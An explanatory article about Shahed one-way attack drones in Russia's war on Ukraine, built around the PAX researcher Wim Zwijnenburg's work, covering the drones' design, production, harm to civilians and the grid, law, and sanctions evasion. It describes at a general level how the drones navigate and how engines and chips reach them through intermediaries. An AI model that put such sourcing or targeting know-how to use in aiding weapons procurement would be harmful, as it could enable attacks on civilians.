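# Wim Zwijnenburg on Iranian Shahed drones in Russia's war on Ukraine

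## Who is Wim Zwijnenburg, and what are the Shahed drones he writes about?

Wim Zwijnenburg is a Dutch researcher who leads the humanitarian disarmament work of PAX, a peace organisation in the Netherlands that investigates armed drones and campaigns for rules on them. The Shahed-136 is a small propeller-driven drone of Iranian design that carries a warhead in its nose and explodes when it hits its target. Russia has fired Shaheds at Ukraine since the autumn of 2022 and now builds its own version, which it calls the Geran-2. Before the first Shaheds reached Kyiv, Zwijnenburg had written about Iranian drones in Yemen and Ethiopia, and much of what he and PAX say about the Shahed draws on other wars.

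PAX began documenting the use and spread of armed drones in 2012, according to *Armed drones*, its account of the project. Between 2015 and 2021 it coordinated the European Forum on Armed Drones, a network of civil society groups, through Zwijnenburg. His author page at the Dutch foreign-affairs magazine Clingendael Spectator, *Wim Zwijnenburg*, still gives him the title of coordinator. His other subject is the damage that wars do to the environment. ICRC's *Wim Zwijnenburg*, a biography on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, mentions field work in Iraq, Syria and Ukraine, a UN award in 2017 for PAX's work on environmental emergencies, and a long association with Bellingcat, a collective that investigates conflicts from public material. The two subjects overlap, since a drone that hits a refinery or a water plant can also harm the environment. In early 2026 Zwijnenburg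 was posting about Turkish-built drones at an Egyptian airbase near Sudan, after helping the *New York Times* and Reuters with satellite images of them.

### Identifying a drone from photographs

Open-source investigation is research using public material, such as photographs, video, trade records and commercial satellite images. Zwijnenburg's method is easiest to follow in his Bellingcat article *Is Ethiopia Flying Iranian-Made Armed Drones?* (2021), about another Iranian aircraft, the Mohajer-6. The Mohajer-6 fires missiles and returns to base, so it is a different kind of weapon from the Shahed, but the same reasoning applies.

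On 3 August 2021, photographs of Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, at an airfield with military officers began to circulate on Facebook. Ethiopia was fighting a war in its Tigray region, and its air force had boasted of modern drones without saying who made them. Bellingcat and other researchers traced the photographs to Semara airport, in a region next to Tigray. The photographs showed an aircraft and a ground control station, the cabin from which crews fly drones, behind the prime minister.

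One picture showed a screen inside the cabin. Zwijnenburg compared it with footage broadcast by an Iranian news channel in 2019 and found the same crosshair and the same layout for latitude and longitude. He then checked footage from Chinese, Turkish and American drones and found no close match.

A satellite image from 2 August showed two aircraft beside the control station, each with a wingspan of ten metres and a length of six. It also showed a Boeing 737 where the prime minister's jet stands in the Facebook pictures, which links the two sets of images. The wingspan ruled out the Chinese Wing Loong II, CH-4 and CH-5 and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which all have longer wings, but not the Chinese Air Sniper or the Turkish Karayel. To separate those two from the Mohajer-6, Zwijnenburg ran the background of the Facebook pictures through an image-enhancement service, compared the nose, tail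 fin and landing gear, and found that the Mohajer-6 fitted best.

Each of these clues is fairly weak alone. A matching screen is evidence only about the software in the cabin, wingspan can only eliminate candidates, and an enhanced image may contain edges that the enhancement software guessed at. The clues are stronger together because they are largely independent and support the same conclusion. Zwijnenburg called the evidence a strong indication but said better images were needed to settle the matter. Janes, the defence publisher, also judged a conclusive identification impossible, though it thought the control station very similar to Iranian ones.

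A later PAX blog dropped the caveats and treated the Mohajer-6's presence at Semara as fact, citing the same sort of evidence, social media posts and satellite images. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Identifying the Drone-Launched Munitions Used in Ethiopian Air Strikes* counted the Mohajer-6 among the Ethiopian air force's three main armed drones, but it credited Zwijnenburg for an image, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. The identification may well be right, but the PAX blog's firmer wording is not in itself new proof.

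Photographs of a parked aircraft could not show who had sold the drones, on what terms, or whether the drones had killed anyone. Flight trackers had spotted Iranian cargo planes at Ethiopian airbases that summer, but the planes' cargo was unknown. Another analyst matched debris in Tigray to an Iranian missile, but Bellingcat could not verify the match.

Shaheds leave wreckage that investigators in Ukraine can collect and take apart, which makes their job easier in one respect. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reported that journalists and open-source researchers disputed Moscow's claim that the drones were made in Russia.

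### Iranian drones before Ukraine

Zwijnenburg's fullest account of Iranian attack drones is in *Violent Skies*, a PAX report from August 2020. In it, Zwijnenburg and Jansen (2020) compared the wars in Yemen and eastern Ukraine and counted at least 40 types of drone from 12 countries.

In Yemen the Houthis, the armed movement that seized the capital in 2014, started with a commercial Chinese quadcopter. Within a few years they were flying eight types of drone. One of these, the Qasef-1, was a renamed Iranian Ababil-T that could carry 30 to 45 kilograms of explosive for 100 to 150 kilometres. Its parts were probably smuggled in from Iran, while workshops in Yemen built an improved version. The Houthis also developed long-range Samad "suicide drones", probably with help from Iranian engineers, according to Zwijnenburg and Jansen. These carried only 16 kilograms but could fly 1,500 kilometres,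 far enough to reach airports and refineries deep in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

It is hard to say how well the drones worked. The Saudi military claimed more than 258 interceptions of Houthi drones. Osprey Flight Solutions, a company that tracks threats to aviation, counted drones and missiles together, with 450 fired since 2015 and 160 intercepted. Zwijnenburg and Jansen warned that the media reports in such data were unverified. They thought the long-range strikes did limited physical damage, but that the drones' reach mattered more because an armed group could now threaten an oil plant far behind the front and force a much richer opponent to rearrange its air defences.

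In eastern Ukraine in 2020, Zwijnenburg and Jansen identified 23 drone models, none of them Iranian. Both sides used drones mainly to find the enemy and direct fire. The Russian-backed separatists also armed commercial quadcopters with small grenades. Russian electronic-warfare specialists traced the radio signals of Ukrainian drones back to their operators, some of whom died in the strikes that followed. Ukraine had bought one-way attack drones from Poland but had not yet used them.

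Long-range drone warfare and the drone war in Ukraine were still separate in 2020, and Russia combined them two years later. Zwijnenburg and Jansen had warned that anyone with commercial parts and the blueprints of a military drone could reproduce it at home, which fairly describes what Russia later did. However, their example was the Houthis, not a large arms producer like Russia.

PAX published its study of Syria on 22 November 2022, according to MEMRI's *Syria Used As International 'Lab' For Military Drone Development And Tactics* (2022). By then, Shaheds had been striking Ukraine for about two months. PAX's own summary, *How Syria Became a Staging Ground for New Drone Wars*, has no by-line, so its findings can be attributed to PAX but not to Zwijnenburg by name. PAX found that at least five states were flying military drones over Syria. Russia had brought in several types, including one-way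 drones, and was applying the lessons in Ukraine. Iran was using Syria to build up forces, including drones, to put pressure on Israel. PAX did not identify Russia's one-way drones in Syria as Shaheds, so the link to Ukraine is Russia's experience with one-way drones as a class, a looser connection than the resemblance between a Samad and a Shahed.

PAX's Iraq study, *Between terror strikes and targeted killings*, followed on 30 October 2023, and PAX announced it without naming an author. It is the study most relevant to the Shahed. In the announcement, PAX described "suicide drones" as long-range aircraft, often made from commercial components, with a large explosive payload and "pseudo precision guidance". Iran and the militias it backs had fired them at American bases in Iraq and Syria and at targets in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, often drawing retaliation.

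In all three studies, the argument that later tactics took shape in these wars is based on copying. Islamic State armed commercial quadcopters, and other armed groups and then regular armies did the same. Iran passed designs and knowledge to its allies, who used them against working air defences, and everyone involved could see what got through. Once a method had worked in one war, the next user needed only the parts, which were getting cheaper, and the knowledge, which was getting easier to obtain.

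Zwijnenburg has published little of his own on Russia's use of the Shahed in Ukraine. He appears to have written no long study of it, although shorter comments may exist in interviews or in the Dutch press. The 2020 study predates the drone's arrival in Ukraine, and the 2021 article concerns a different drone in Ethiopia. PAX's 2022 and 2023 studies touch on Ukraine, or on similar drones elsewhere, but their announcements do not credit him as an author. His piece for Clingendael Spectator is a Dutch opinion article titled after the American Reaper, and his posts of early 2026 deal with Sudan.

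### How a Shahed-136 works

A crew launches the drone from a frame at a slight upward angle, so it needs no runway. A rocket booster pushes it into the air and drops away at once, and a four-cylinder piston engine takes over. The engine is Iranian-made and possibly a copy of a German one, according to Wikipedia's *HESA Shahed 136*. According to a later version of the article, the frame is portable, so crews can move and fire from somewhere else.

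Before launch, the crew enters the target's coordinates. The basic model has no remote guidance, so nobody can steer it after that. The drone follows its route using inertial and satellite navigation. Inertial navigation uses motion sensors to add up every acceleration and turn since take-off. It can't be jammed, but small errors accumulate over a flight of several hours. Satellite navigation corrects these errors by supplying a fresh position, but its signals are faint, and a defender can drown them out or broadcast false ones.

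GIJN describes the weapon as fairly accurate, while PAX calls its guidance "pseudo precision guidance". Both descriptions can be true. A power station doesn't move, so good coordinates are enough to hit it. But if the coordinates are wrong, or jamming has pushed the drone off course, the basic model can't check what is below it before it explodes.

In the first months of the campaign, Arab News' *Drone havoc in Ukraine puts Iran’s asymmetric warfare advantage into sharp relief* gave the Shahed's range as roughly 2,000 kilometres and its explosive payload as 30 kilograms. That is about twice the payload of the Houthis' Samad drone and a third more range. The Shahed's weakness is that it flies slowly, and Russia has generally used it against infrastructure or in combination with missiles and rockets.

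The Shahed's price is uncertain, despite its reputation for being cheap. Hackers who said they had broken into the mail servers of Sahara Thunder, a company under Iran's Revolutionary Guards, released documents in which Russia agreed to pay $193,000 per drone for a batch of 6,000, or $290,000 each for 2,000. The larger order would cost about $1.16 billion. The Kyiv Independent reported the leak and cited officials who told the *Washington Post* that American intelligence agencies did not dispute the documents. These were one seller's wartime prices to one buyer, and Russia presumably spends less on each drone it builds at home.

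Many writers call the Shahed a loitering munition. Arab News did, *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) puts Russia's Geran drones in that category, and PAX's summary on Syria groups the terms as "one-way drones or loitering munitions". Strictly speaking, a loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives. It needs a sensor to search with and, usually, a radio link to its operator. The basic Shahed flies to a fixed location instead. Open Source Munitions Portal, a reference project for identifying weapons, describes the Shahed-136 and the related Shahed-131 as essentially guided missiles and calls them one-way attack drones. CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of the counter-terrorism centre at West Point, uses the same term.

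The distinction has some practical importance, because the operator of a loitering munition may still break off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the target. With the basic Shahed, a person makes the whole decision before launch, possibly hours before the drone hits.

### From Iranian deliveries to Russian production

Iran has been sending Russia drones and drone technology, probably since about early 2022, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s drone pipeline* (2026). Years of sanctions had left Tehran short of money. Later in 2022 the two governments agreed to set up a factory in Russia, and Iranian blueprints and technology went to a plant at Alabuga, in Tatarstan.

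Drawing on leaked documents, *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) described a $1.75 billion contract with Iran, which was to supply the first few thousand warheads before Alabuga made its own. By 2024 Alabuga was instead ordering thousands of warheads from other Russian firms, because it intended to give the army significantly more drones than it had first planned. Albright and colleagues could not confirm the documents directly, but found them consistent with battlefield reports and earlier leaks.

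The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* put the goal at 6,000 drones by September 2025. Russia far exceeded that pace. In May 2025, CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, described a Russian-made weapon already in mass production, with smuggled Western electronics and Chinese parts. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that by February 2026 Russia could make hundreds of Geran-2s a day. Even at 200 a day, 6,000 drones would take a month. Some reports still call the drones "Iranian-made", as DW did in 2026 when it put the total fired at Ukraine above 57,000, but that description of where Russia gets them is out of date.

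United24 Media's *What Are Iranian Shahed Drones Capable Of?* lists newer versions that resist jamming, send flight data back over mobile phone networks, or release small piloted drones in mid-air. A data link brings a Shahed closer to being a drone that an operator can redirect, so the objection to calling Shaheds "loitering munitions" is weaker for some newer versions than for the basic model.

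Russia has also been working on the drone's main weakness. Its newer versions replace the propeller with a jet engine, which leaves defenders less time to react. Wreckage from early January 2026 pointed to a new high-speed model, Asia Times reported, and Ukrainian intelligence expected Russian output to reach 1,000 drones a day soon. Iran kept building its own Shaheds. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, it launched Shaheds and ballistic missiles across the Middle East, mainly at American bases and embassies, according to Kyiv Independent.

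## What harm do Shahed attacks do to Ukrainian civilians and the power supply?

Zwijnenburg's closest work on this question is a study of Ukraine's power grid, *Risks and impacts from attacks on energy infrastructure in Ukraine* (Nikolaieva and Zwijnenburg, 2022), which doesn't use the word "Shahed". Nikolaieva and Zwijnenburg gathered reports of attacks on energy sites from the news, social media and partner organisations, and checked what they could against satellite images. They found 213 reported incidents from February to November 2022 and verified 63 of them.

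The verified incidents took place in 17 of Ukraine's 24 regions. Most involved transformer substations, especially those running at 330 kilovolts, the main transmission voltage in Ukraine. A substation of this kind often feeds a whole city, so damage to one site can cut off a great many people. The heaviest attacks came in October 2022 and damaged 40% of the country's generation and transmission facilities. (In its news item on the study, PAX turned the 213 incidents into 213 damaged power plants and the 63 verified ones into 63 substations. That can't be right, since Ukraine has only about 80 nuclear, thermal and hydroelectric plants by the study's own count.)

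Nikolaieva and Zwijnenburg mostly wrote about missiles and drones together, and missiles did much of the damage. On 10 October 2022 alone, Russia fired more than 80 cruise missiles. The clearest case of drone damage in their timeline came on 26 and 27 October, when drone attacks in central Ukraine cut the power supply to Kyiv and the surrounding region by 30%. Those drones were probably Shaheds, given the date and the distance.

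### From a burnt substation to a cold flat

Nikolaieva and Zwijnenburg examined one attack in detail, on the Dniprovska substation near the town of Vilnohirsk. A 750-kilovolt line connects the substation to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, more than 100 kilometres away, which Russia has occupied since March 2022. Before the invasion the plant had four such lines, but by October 2022 only this one still worked. The plant's reactors were in cold shutdown by the end of that month but still needed electricity to cool their fuel.

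Satellite images from 11 October show smoke rising from a large fire at the substation's shunt reactors, which are large coils that stop the voltage on long lines from rising too high. The next day Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, reported that the substation had failed and that the nuclear plant had to fall back on diesel generators. Engineers restored the line within hours. On 17 October a second fire broke out in the same place, and Energoatom again reported that the plant needed its diesel generators. Two days later, images showed burn marks beside four of the six shunt reactors. Images of the nuclear plant also showed smoke from the chimneys of the generator buildings, which supports Energoatom's account.

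There is no public evidence of which weapon hit the substation. Energoatom blamed missiles, and a large crater elsewhere on the site also suggests a missile strike. So the best-documented attack in Zwijnenburg's work on the grid may not have involved a Shahed. Still, substations are fixed targets, which suit Shaheds, and damage to one affects other places connected to it by power lines.

The diesel generators worked, and the authors did not link this attack to harm at any particular home or hospital. They wrote that when the power goes out, water pumps, filters and sewage works usually stop, heating fails and food spoils. People then burn wood or run generators, which pollutes the air.

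A UN Commission of Inquiry has since documented civilians' experiences in the winter of 2025–26, when temperatures fell to minus 21°C and millions of people went without heating, electricity, water and gas for long periods. The Commission drew on the accounts of 255 people in nine regions, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026). A 53-year-old man in Kyiv fought to stay awake at night because he was afraid of freezing to death in his sleep. Older people stayed in unheated flats during air raids because a power cut could trap them in the lift on the way to a shelter. Lederer's *Russia committed war crimes in Ukraine by attacking its energy grid* (2026) reports the Commission's finding that some hospital patients lost the use of devices that kept them alive. The Commission blamed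 waves of hundreds of drones and missiles at a time, so its evidence does not show how much of the harm Shaheds caused.

### Pollution

Strikes on energy sites also cause pollution, Zwijnenburg's other main subject. A damaged power station can release heavy fuel oil, asbestos and polychlorinated biphenyls, which are highly carcinogenic. Nikolaieva and Zwijnenburg published a satellite image from August 2022 that shows an oil spill beside the Vuhlehirska power plant.

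Power cuts can also cause pollution at sites that no weapon has hit. When a sewage works loses power, untreated water runs into rivers. In the Donbas coal basin, pumps keep old mines dry, and if they stop, contaminated water rises and explosive methane builds up underground. Ukraine also has 465 storage sites holding more than six billion tons of industrial waste, and factories constantly pump more waste into such sites. Even a short power cut can cause a spill.

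Most of these harms are risks, and the study measured much less harm. Apart from the oil spill, the main example is a raised level of ammonium nitrogen in the Siversky Donets river. The authors wrote that outbreaks of disease are "inevitable" where toxic or pathogenic substances contaminate water, air and soil, but gave no example of one in Ukraine. Satellites can detect a fire or an oil slick but not pollutants in groundwater, and the authors called for teams to take samples on site.

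### Did Russia launch 6,000 Shaheds in a month?

On 17 October 2025, Roos Boer of PAX told the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that Russia had launched over 6,000 Shaheds into Ukraine in July 2025 alone, "killing civilians and destroying residential areas". Boer was delivering PAX's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2025) on behalf of 19 organisations. Zwijnenburg's name is not on the statement.

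Boer also called armed drones "weapons of terror against civilians", but was speaking generally about their use in wars from Ukraine and Sudan to Gaza and Myanmar. Boer's phrase "deliberate terror campaign" referred to commercial drones used to hunt down individual civilians, not Shaheds.

The figure of 6,000 is right only if it includes decoys. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, put the July total at 6,297 but estimated that only 3,715 were strike drones. The rest were decoys, meant mainly to distract defenders and use up their ammunition, though some carry a small charge. The July split is approximate because Ukraine only began publishing the number of strike drones that September, so Anokhin applied their 59% share from later months to July.

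According to official figures, Russia launched 5,131 drones in December 2025, including 3,065 strike drones, and Ukraine reported 4,245 interceptions. Anokhin subtracted the interceptions from the launches and called the remaining 886 drones "hits", equal to 17% of all launches or 29% of the strike drones.

Both percentages are probably too high. The second assumes that no decoy got through, and both assume that every drone that got through hit something. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted these separately for June 2026, when 571 drones evaded interception and Russia's drones struck 485 objects. If the same ratio held in December, the 886 "hits" would be closer to 750. The interception figures come from Ukraine's military, which has an interest in showing that its defences work. But an intercepted drone can still do harm when its wreckage falls.

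The share of drones that gets through depends heavily on the size of the attack. On the night of 5 December, Russia launched 653 drones and only 60, or 9%, got through. On 11 December, 45% did. Anokhin attributes this to the biggest waves accompanying missiles, when the drones' more important task is to exhaust the air defences. CSIS similarly said that drone saturation opens the way for more advanced weapons. If so, a Shahed that Ukraine shoots down can still contribute to the damage by helping a missile get through.

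The 6,000 launches Boer cites are now typical for a month. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s best defence against Putin’s energy war* (2025) puts Russian launches of this type of drone at about 330 in June 2024 and over 5,400 a year later. Since then the number has grown much more slowly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) gives a total of 6,583 for April 2026, including 4,335 strike drones. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) cites Ukrainian General Staff figures of 6,473 launches and 4,859 drones destroyed in October 2026. It is unclear whether the October total includes decoys.

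The bigger change in 2026 is the use of jet engines. In October Ukraine stopped 89% of the propeller-driven Shaheds but only 66% of the jets. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that adds up the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports, counted 6,421 launches and 5,284 drones downed in November. Jets made up 44% of the launches but about two-thirds of the drones that got through. These totals are approximate, as the newsletter's October count is almost 500 below the General Staff's. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) fits the same pattern, counting 255 jets and only about 70 other drones that got past the defences in the last full week of November. The number of drones getting through roughly doubled in five months, from 571 in June to more than 1,100 in November.

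### How many civilians do Shaheds kill?

Nobody has published a good figure for this. UN monitors verify civilian casualties one by one and sort them by weapon, but they put Shaheds and missiles in the same category. The numbers for October 2026 come from UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026):

| Weapon | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
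| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 |
| Glide bombs dropped by aircraft | 92 | 331 |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 |
| All causes | 372 | 1,981 |

Shaheds killed at most 177 of the civilians whose deaths the UN verified in October, and probably far fewer, since Russia also used ballistic missiles heavily that month. In the first ten months of 2026, the UN counted 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured by all weapons, 63% more casualties than in the same period of 2025. Since February 2022, the war has killed almost 18,000 civilians and injured almost 58,000, according to Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026).

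Some of the worst attacks did not involve Shaheds. On 2 November 2026, bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people had come to collect aid. Ukrainian authorities put the dead at 72, according to UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). Operators of short-range drones can usually see the person they are about to hit. In 2025 the UN Commission found that Russia had committed a crime against humanity by using these drones to drive civilians from their homes, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025). That finding concerns the drones in Boer's "terror campaign" and does not apply to the Shahed.

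The Shahed's share of the damage to the grid is just as hard to work out. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, reported that 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones targeted the sites of Ukraine's grid operator between 1 January and 24 February 2026. The drone figure looks high. Yemets and Pohorilov (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s energy system remains Russia’s primary target in air attacks* that British intelligence put Russia's drone launches in January at about 4,400. At that rate, Russia would have launched about 7,800 drones in the period, and nearly all of them would have been aimed at one company. More drones also need not mean more damage. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026) found that missiles were causing more targeted and extensive damage in January than before.

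### What the law forbids

The main rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. An object is one if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A power station is normally civilian, but it can become a military objective if, for example, it supplies an arms factory.

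Even then, the attack has to be proportionate. It is unlawful if the civilian harm the commander should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Proportionality depends on what the commander could foresee, not on how the attack turned out. After four winters of blackouts, a Russian commander can hardly claim to be unaware of the harm to residents when a city loses its heating.

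The protocol also bans attacks whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Causing fear as a by-product is not enough, since almost any bombing does that. Boer's phrase "weapons of terror" fairly describes life under Shaheds, but as a legal claim it would need evidence that the people ordering the attacks meant primarily to spread terror.

Moscow denies that it targets civilians. After the strikes of 10 October 2022, President Putin said Russia had hit energy, military command and communications sites in response to the explosion on the Crimean bridge. Since then the defence ministry has usually described the targets as military sites, arms plants and the energy facilities that supply them. This argument has some merit, because the army and the arms industry use the same grid as civilians, and Nikolaieva and Zwijnenburg noted that the strikes had also affected military and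 industrial users. But it would have to be true of each site, and it is weakest for the plants that heat city flats in winter.

A single Shahed hitting a block of flats is poor evidence of intent to hit civilians, because jamming may have pushed it off course. The UN Commission relied on a pattern of attacks over several winters, which is much stronger evidence. In October 2026 it concluded that the commanders knew the heating plants they targeted were indispensable to civilians, and that Russian officials had publicly announced further attacks and referred to a plan for them. One announcement was an August defence ministry statement that included the words "in winter you will freeze", according to *Комісія ООН назвала удари Росії по енергетиці України воєнними злочинами* (2026) on h.ua, a news aggregator and not a first-hand source. The Commission found that Russia had committed war crimes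 by intentionally attacking civilian objects, and crimes against humanity because the attacks followed a state policy of depriving civilians of power and making them suffer.

That is firmer than the Commission's earlier position, reported in Ukrinform's *Russian attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure may amount to crimes against humanity*, that the attacks "may amount to" crimes against humanity. Russia did not answer the Commission's letters or give it access, so the Commission also could not properly investigate Ukraine's strikes on Russian energy sites. The Commission is not a court, and no Russian commander has faced its evidence at trial. Its findings concern deliberate attacks on civilian objects and deliberate suffering, which is a similar charge to violating the ban on terror but not the same one.

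## How do Western parts reach Shahed drones despite sanctions?

Zwijnenburg's published comments on drone parts predate the Shahed's arrival in Ukraine, but they describe the supply problem fairly well. In their 2020 study, Zwijnenburg and Jansen noted that the Tachion, a small Russian reconnaissance drone seen in the Donbas, relied on parts from Japan, Sweden, Germany, China and Israel. When PAX released the study, Zwijnenburg said existing export controls were too "limited in scope and participation" to keep drones out of the wrong hands. Export controls require a state's permission before listed goods or technology leave the country, so their reach depends on which goods are listed and which countries apply the rules.

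PAX goes further on its armed drones page, which is unsigned and names Zwijnenburg only as the contact, claiming that existing controls do not cover "military drones made with commercial parts and components". In their 2025 UN statement, PAX and its co-signatories added that armed groups and states import drone parts "under civilian pretexts". Wreckage from Ukraine supports the point about civilian trade, but the claim about export controls is only partly right.

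### How investigators trace a part

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, explains its method in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written with the export-control consultant David Hayes. Working with the Ukrainian authorities, its investigators photograph the wreckage and its parts and record every marking. A chip usually carries a brand, a model number and a date code, which often gives the week of manufacture. Any chip made in 2023 must have reached Russia after the sanctions of February 2022, though one made in 2021 may have arrived before them.

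CAR then asks the part's maker who bought it. It sent more than 1,500 such requests between February 2022 and April 2025, covering Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. The maker's records typically lead to a distributor, whose records lead to a trader, often in China or Hong Kong.

In 2023, for example, CAR found a Japanese part in a Shahed-136 in Ukraine. The maker confirmed that UN experts had found the same model of part in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. Both parts came from a production batch that went to a Hong Kong company in 2017, with a Chinese electronics firm as the supposed end user. The Hong Kong company was not under sanctions at the time, but it is now.

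Parts are often harder to trace. Many chip companies only design their chips and leave production to factories in other countries, so an American brand doesn't mean the chip came from America. Some parts are counterfeit. Cheap chips also have no serial numbers, so a date code may lead to a long list of possible buyers.

CAR's sample of 20 Shahed-136s and their Russian versions, documented between 2022 and 2024, contained nearly 2,000 parts. Investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 parts, and all but 15 of those came from companies in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran. The unidentified parts could include more Russian or Iranian ones, but it would take hundreds to change the proportion much. Across all the Iranian drones CAR examined in Ukraine, 48% of the parts carried American brands. CAR found no evidence that the manufacturers had sold drone parts directly to Iran, or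 to Russia after the invasion, or that they knew where the parts would end up.

Some parts travelled quickly. A Chinese company made a voltage converter between 9 and 15 January 2023, and just over three months later, on 22 April, it was recovered in Ukraine inside a Shahed built in Iran.

Russia can replace some foreign electronics with its own when it wants to. In a Kh-69 cruise missile from August 2024, 29% of the parts made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023. The Shaheds show no such shift, perhaps because their parts are still easy to buy. Most of those parts are ordinary electronics, though FlightGlobal reported an earlier CAR finding that Shaheds also contained tactical-grade motion sensors for inertial navigation.

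### The Limbach engine

The Shahed-136's engine is a German design, the Limbach L550E. *The Cat's Out of the Bag*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that studies arms proliferation, traces the engine over 20 years. According to leaked US diplomatic cables, Iran probably acquired up to 34 of the engines in 2005 and 2006 through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The intermediaries falsified export papers and shipped the engines through other countries in the Middle East.

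Thirty-four engines can keep a small fleet of reconnaissance drones flying for years, but a one-way drone destroys its engine on its only mission, so Iran needed a way to get thousands. By March 2011, an Iranian company called Mado was advertising the MD550, a copy of the Limbach engine. That December, the Limbach family sold its firm to Shuide Chen, a Germany-based businessman from Xiamen, China. Another businessman, Congming Chen, founded Xiamen Limbach in 2012 to make and sell the engines in China, and in 2017 a company he controlled bought the German firm outright. Meanwhile, a Beijing drone company had begun advertising Mado's copies.

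It is unclear how much these Chinese connections helped Iran. Mado may have learned to build the engine by itself and sold its surplus in China. However, the US Treasury said in November 2025 that a Hong Kong company belonging to Mado's Chinese business partner had recently paid more than $450,000 for aluminium castings and spark plug caps, which go into engines. The Wisconsin Project says the evidence is circumstantial and does not prove that any Limbach company sold engines or parts to Iran.

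The evidence on Russia is firmer. In the second half of 2023, the Russian arms maker Kupol started producing a version of the Shahed called the Garpiya, with L550E engines that it bought from Xiamen Limbach through intermediaries. The United States sanctioned Xiamen Limbach in October 2024, and the EU followed in December. The EU also suspects the company of sharing the engine design with makers of Shahed engines. Shortly before the sanctions, Congming Chen's group set up another Limbach company in Xi'an.

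A ban on shipping the engine from Germany would now achieve little, because China has the design and the factories. According to Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis*, buyers can get almost unlimited numbers of Shahed engines directly from Chinese manufacturers. The Wisconsin Project concludes that governments should have examined the sale of the company more closely, and should screen foreign investment in firms that make such goods.

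### Dutch chips and Chinese traders

In November 2025 the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws published an investigation of foreign parts in Russian weapons. Two-thirds of the 53 Dutch parts with a readable date were from after the invasion, according to DutchNews' *Dutch chips being found in Russian drones despite export ban* (2025). The European Conservative's *Dutch Tech Keeps Appearing in Russian Arms, Investigation Finds* gives a similar share but counts 32 Dutch chips. The investigation also covered missiles and other weapons, so neither number measures how common Dutch chips are in Shaheds.

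Frank Slijper, an arms trade expert at PAX, and Maaike Okano-Heijmans of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, cautioned that the chips' presence did not necessarily mean that their makers had deliberately broken sanctions. According to a Dutch government briefing published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, a few Dutch producers sell about 100 billion cheap chips a year through official distributors in Asia, mainly in Hong Kong and China, and rogue traders divert some of them to Russia. The producers also found that a significant share of the supposedly Dutch chips recovered in Ukraine were fakes.

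Kyiv Independent's *NOS investigation* (2023) reported that millions of Dutch chips had reached Russia since the invasion, and that a small group of Chinese companies was repeatedly involved. More recently, Kyiv Independent and its partners found customs records of thousands of banned Western components going to Russia through China, Hong Kong and a few other places. According to Ukrainian intelligence files, some Western parts arrive inside finished Chinese devices, which makes them harder for customs officers to spot.

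Efforts to keep Western parts out of Shaheds may have made some progress in 2026. On 10 April Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said that a new analysis of Shaheds had found no parts from the Dutch chipmaker NXP, RBC-Ukraine reported. Vlasiuk had met NXP in January, and the company had reviewed its procedures. He saw "cautious progress", according to Kyiv Post's *Sanctions Envoy*. But the analysis covered drones from one day's attack, and NXP is not the only Dutch chipmaker. The drones also contained American parts and parts from the Swiss-based STMicroelectronics made in late 2025, and a larger share of Chinese parts than before.

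Daly (2026), in *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones*, describes a Ukrainian forensic analysis of a Geran-2 used in a 24 March 2026 strike on Ivano-Frankivsk that killed a National Guardsman and his 15-year-old daughter. This analysis too found foreign parts only months old. According to Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components*, journalists from OCCRP, an investigative reporting network, identified hundreds of parts in Geran-2s, of which only a few dozen were Russian, and traced more than a hundred to about 20 European companies.

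The Institute for Science and International Security identified computing modules that process camera images on board the Lancet-3, a different Russian drone, among other parts that anyone can buy. Such modules could help a drone find its target without an operator. The basic Shahed has no camera, so the finding matters more for newer versions.

### Do export controls cover these parts?

PAX's claim doesn't distinguish between the finished drone and its parts. The finished Shahed flies much further than 300 kilometres, so it falls under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among states to restrict exports of missiles and drones, even if it contains commercial parts. PAX's claim is better supported for the parts, since Hayes reports that very few of those found in Shaheds met the regime's threshold.

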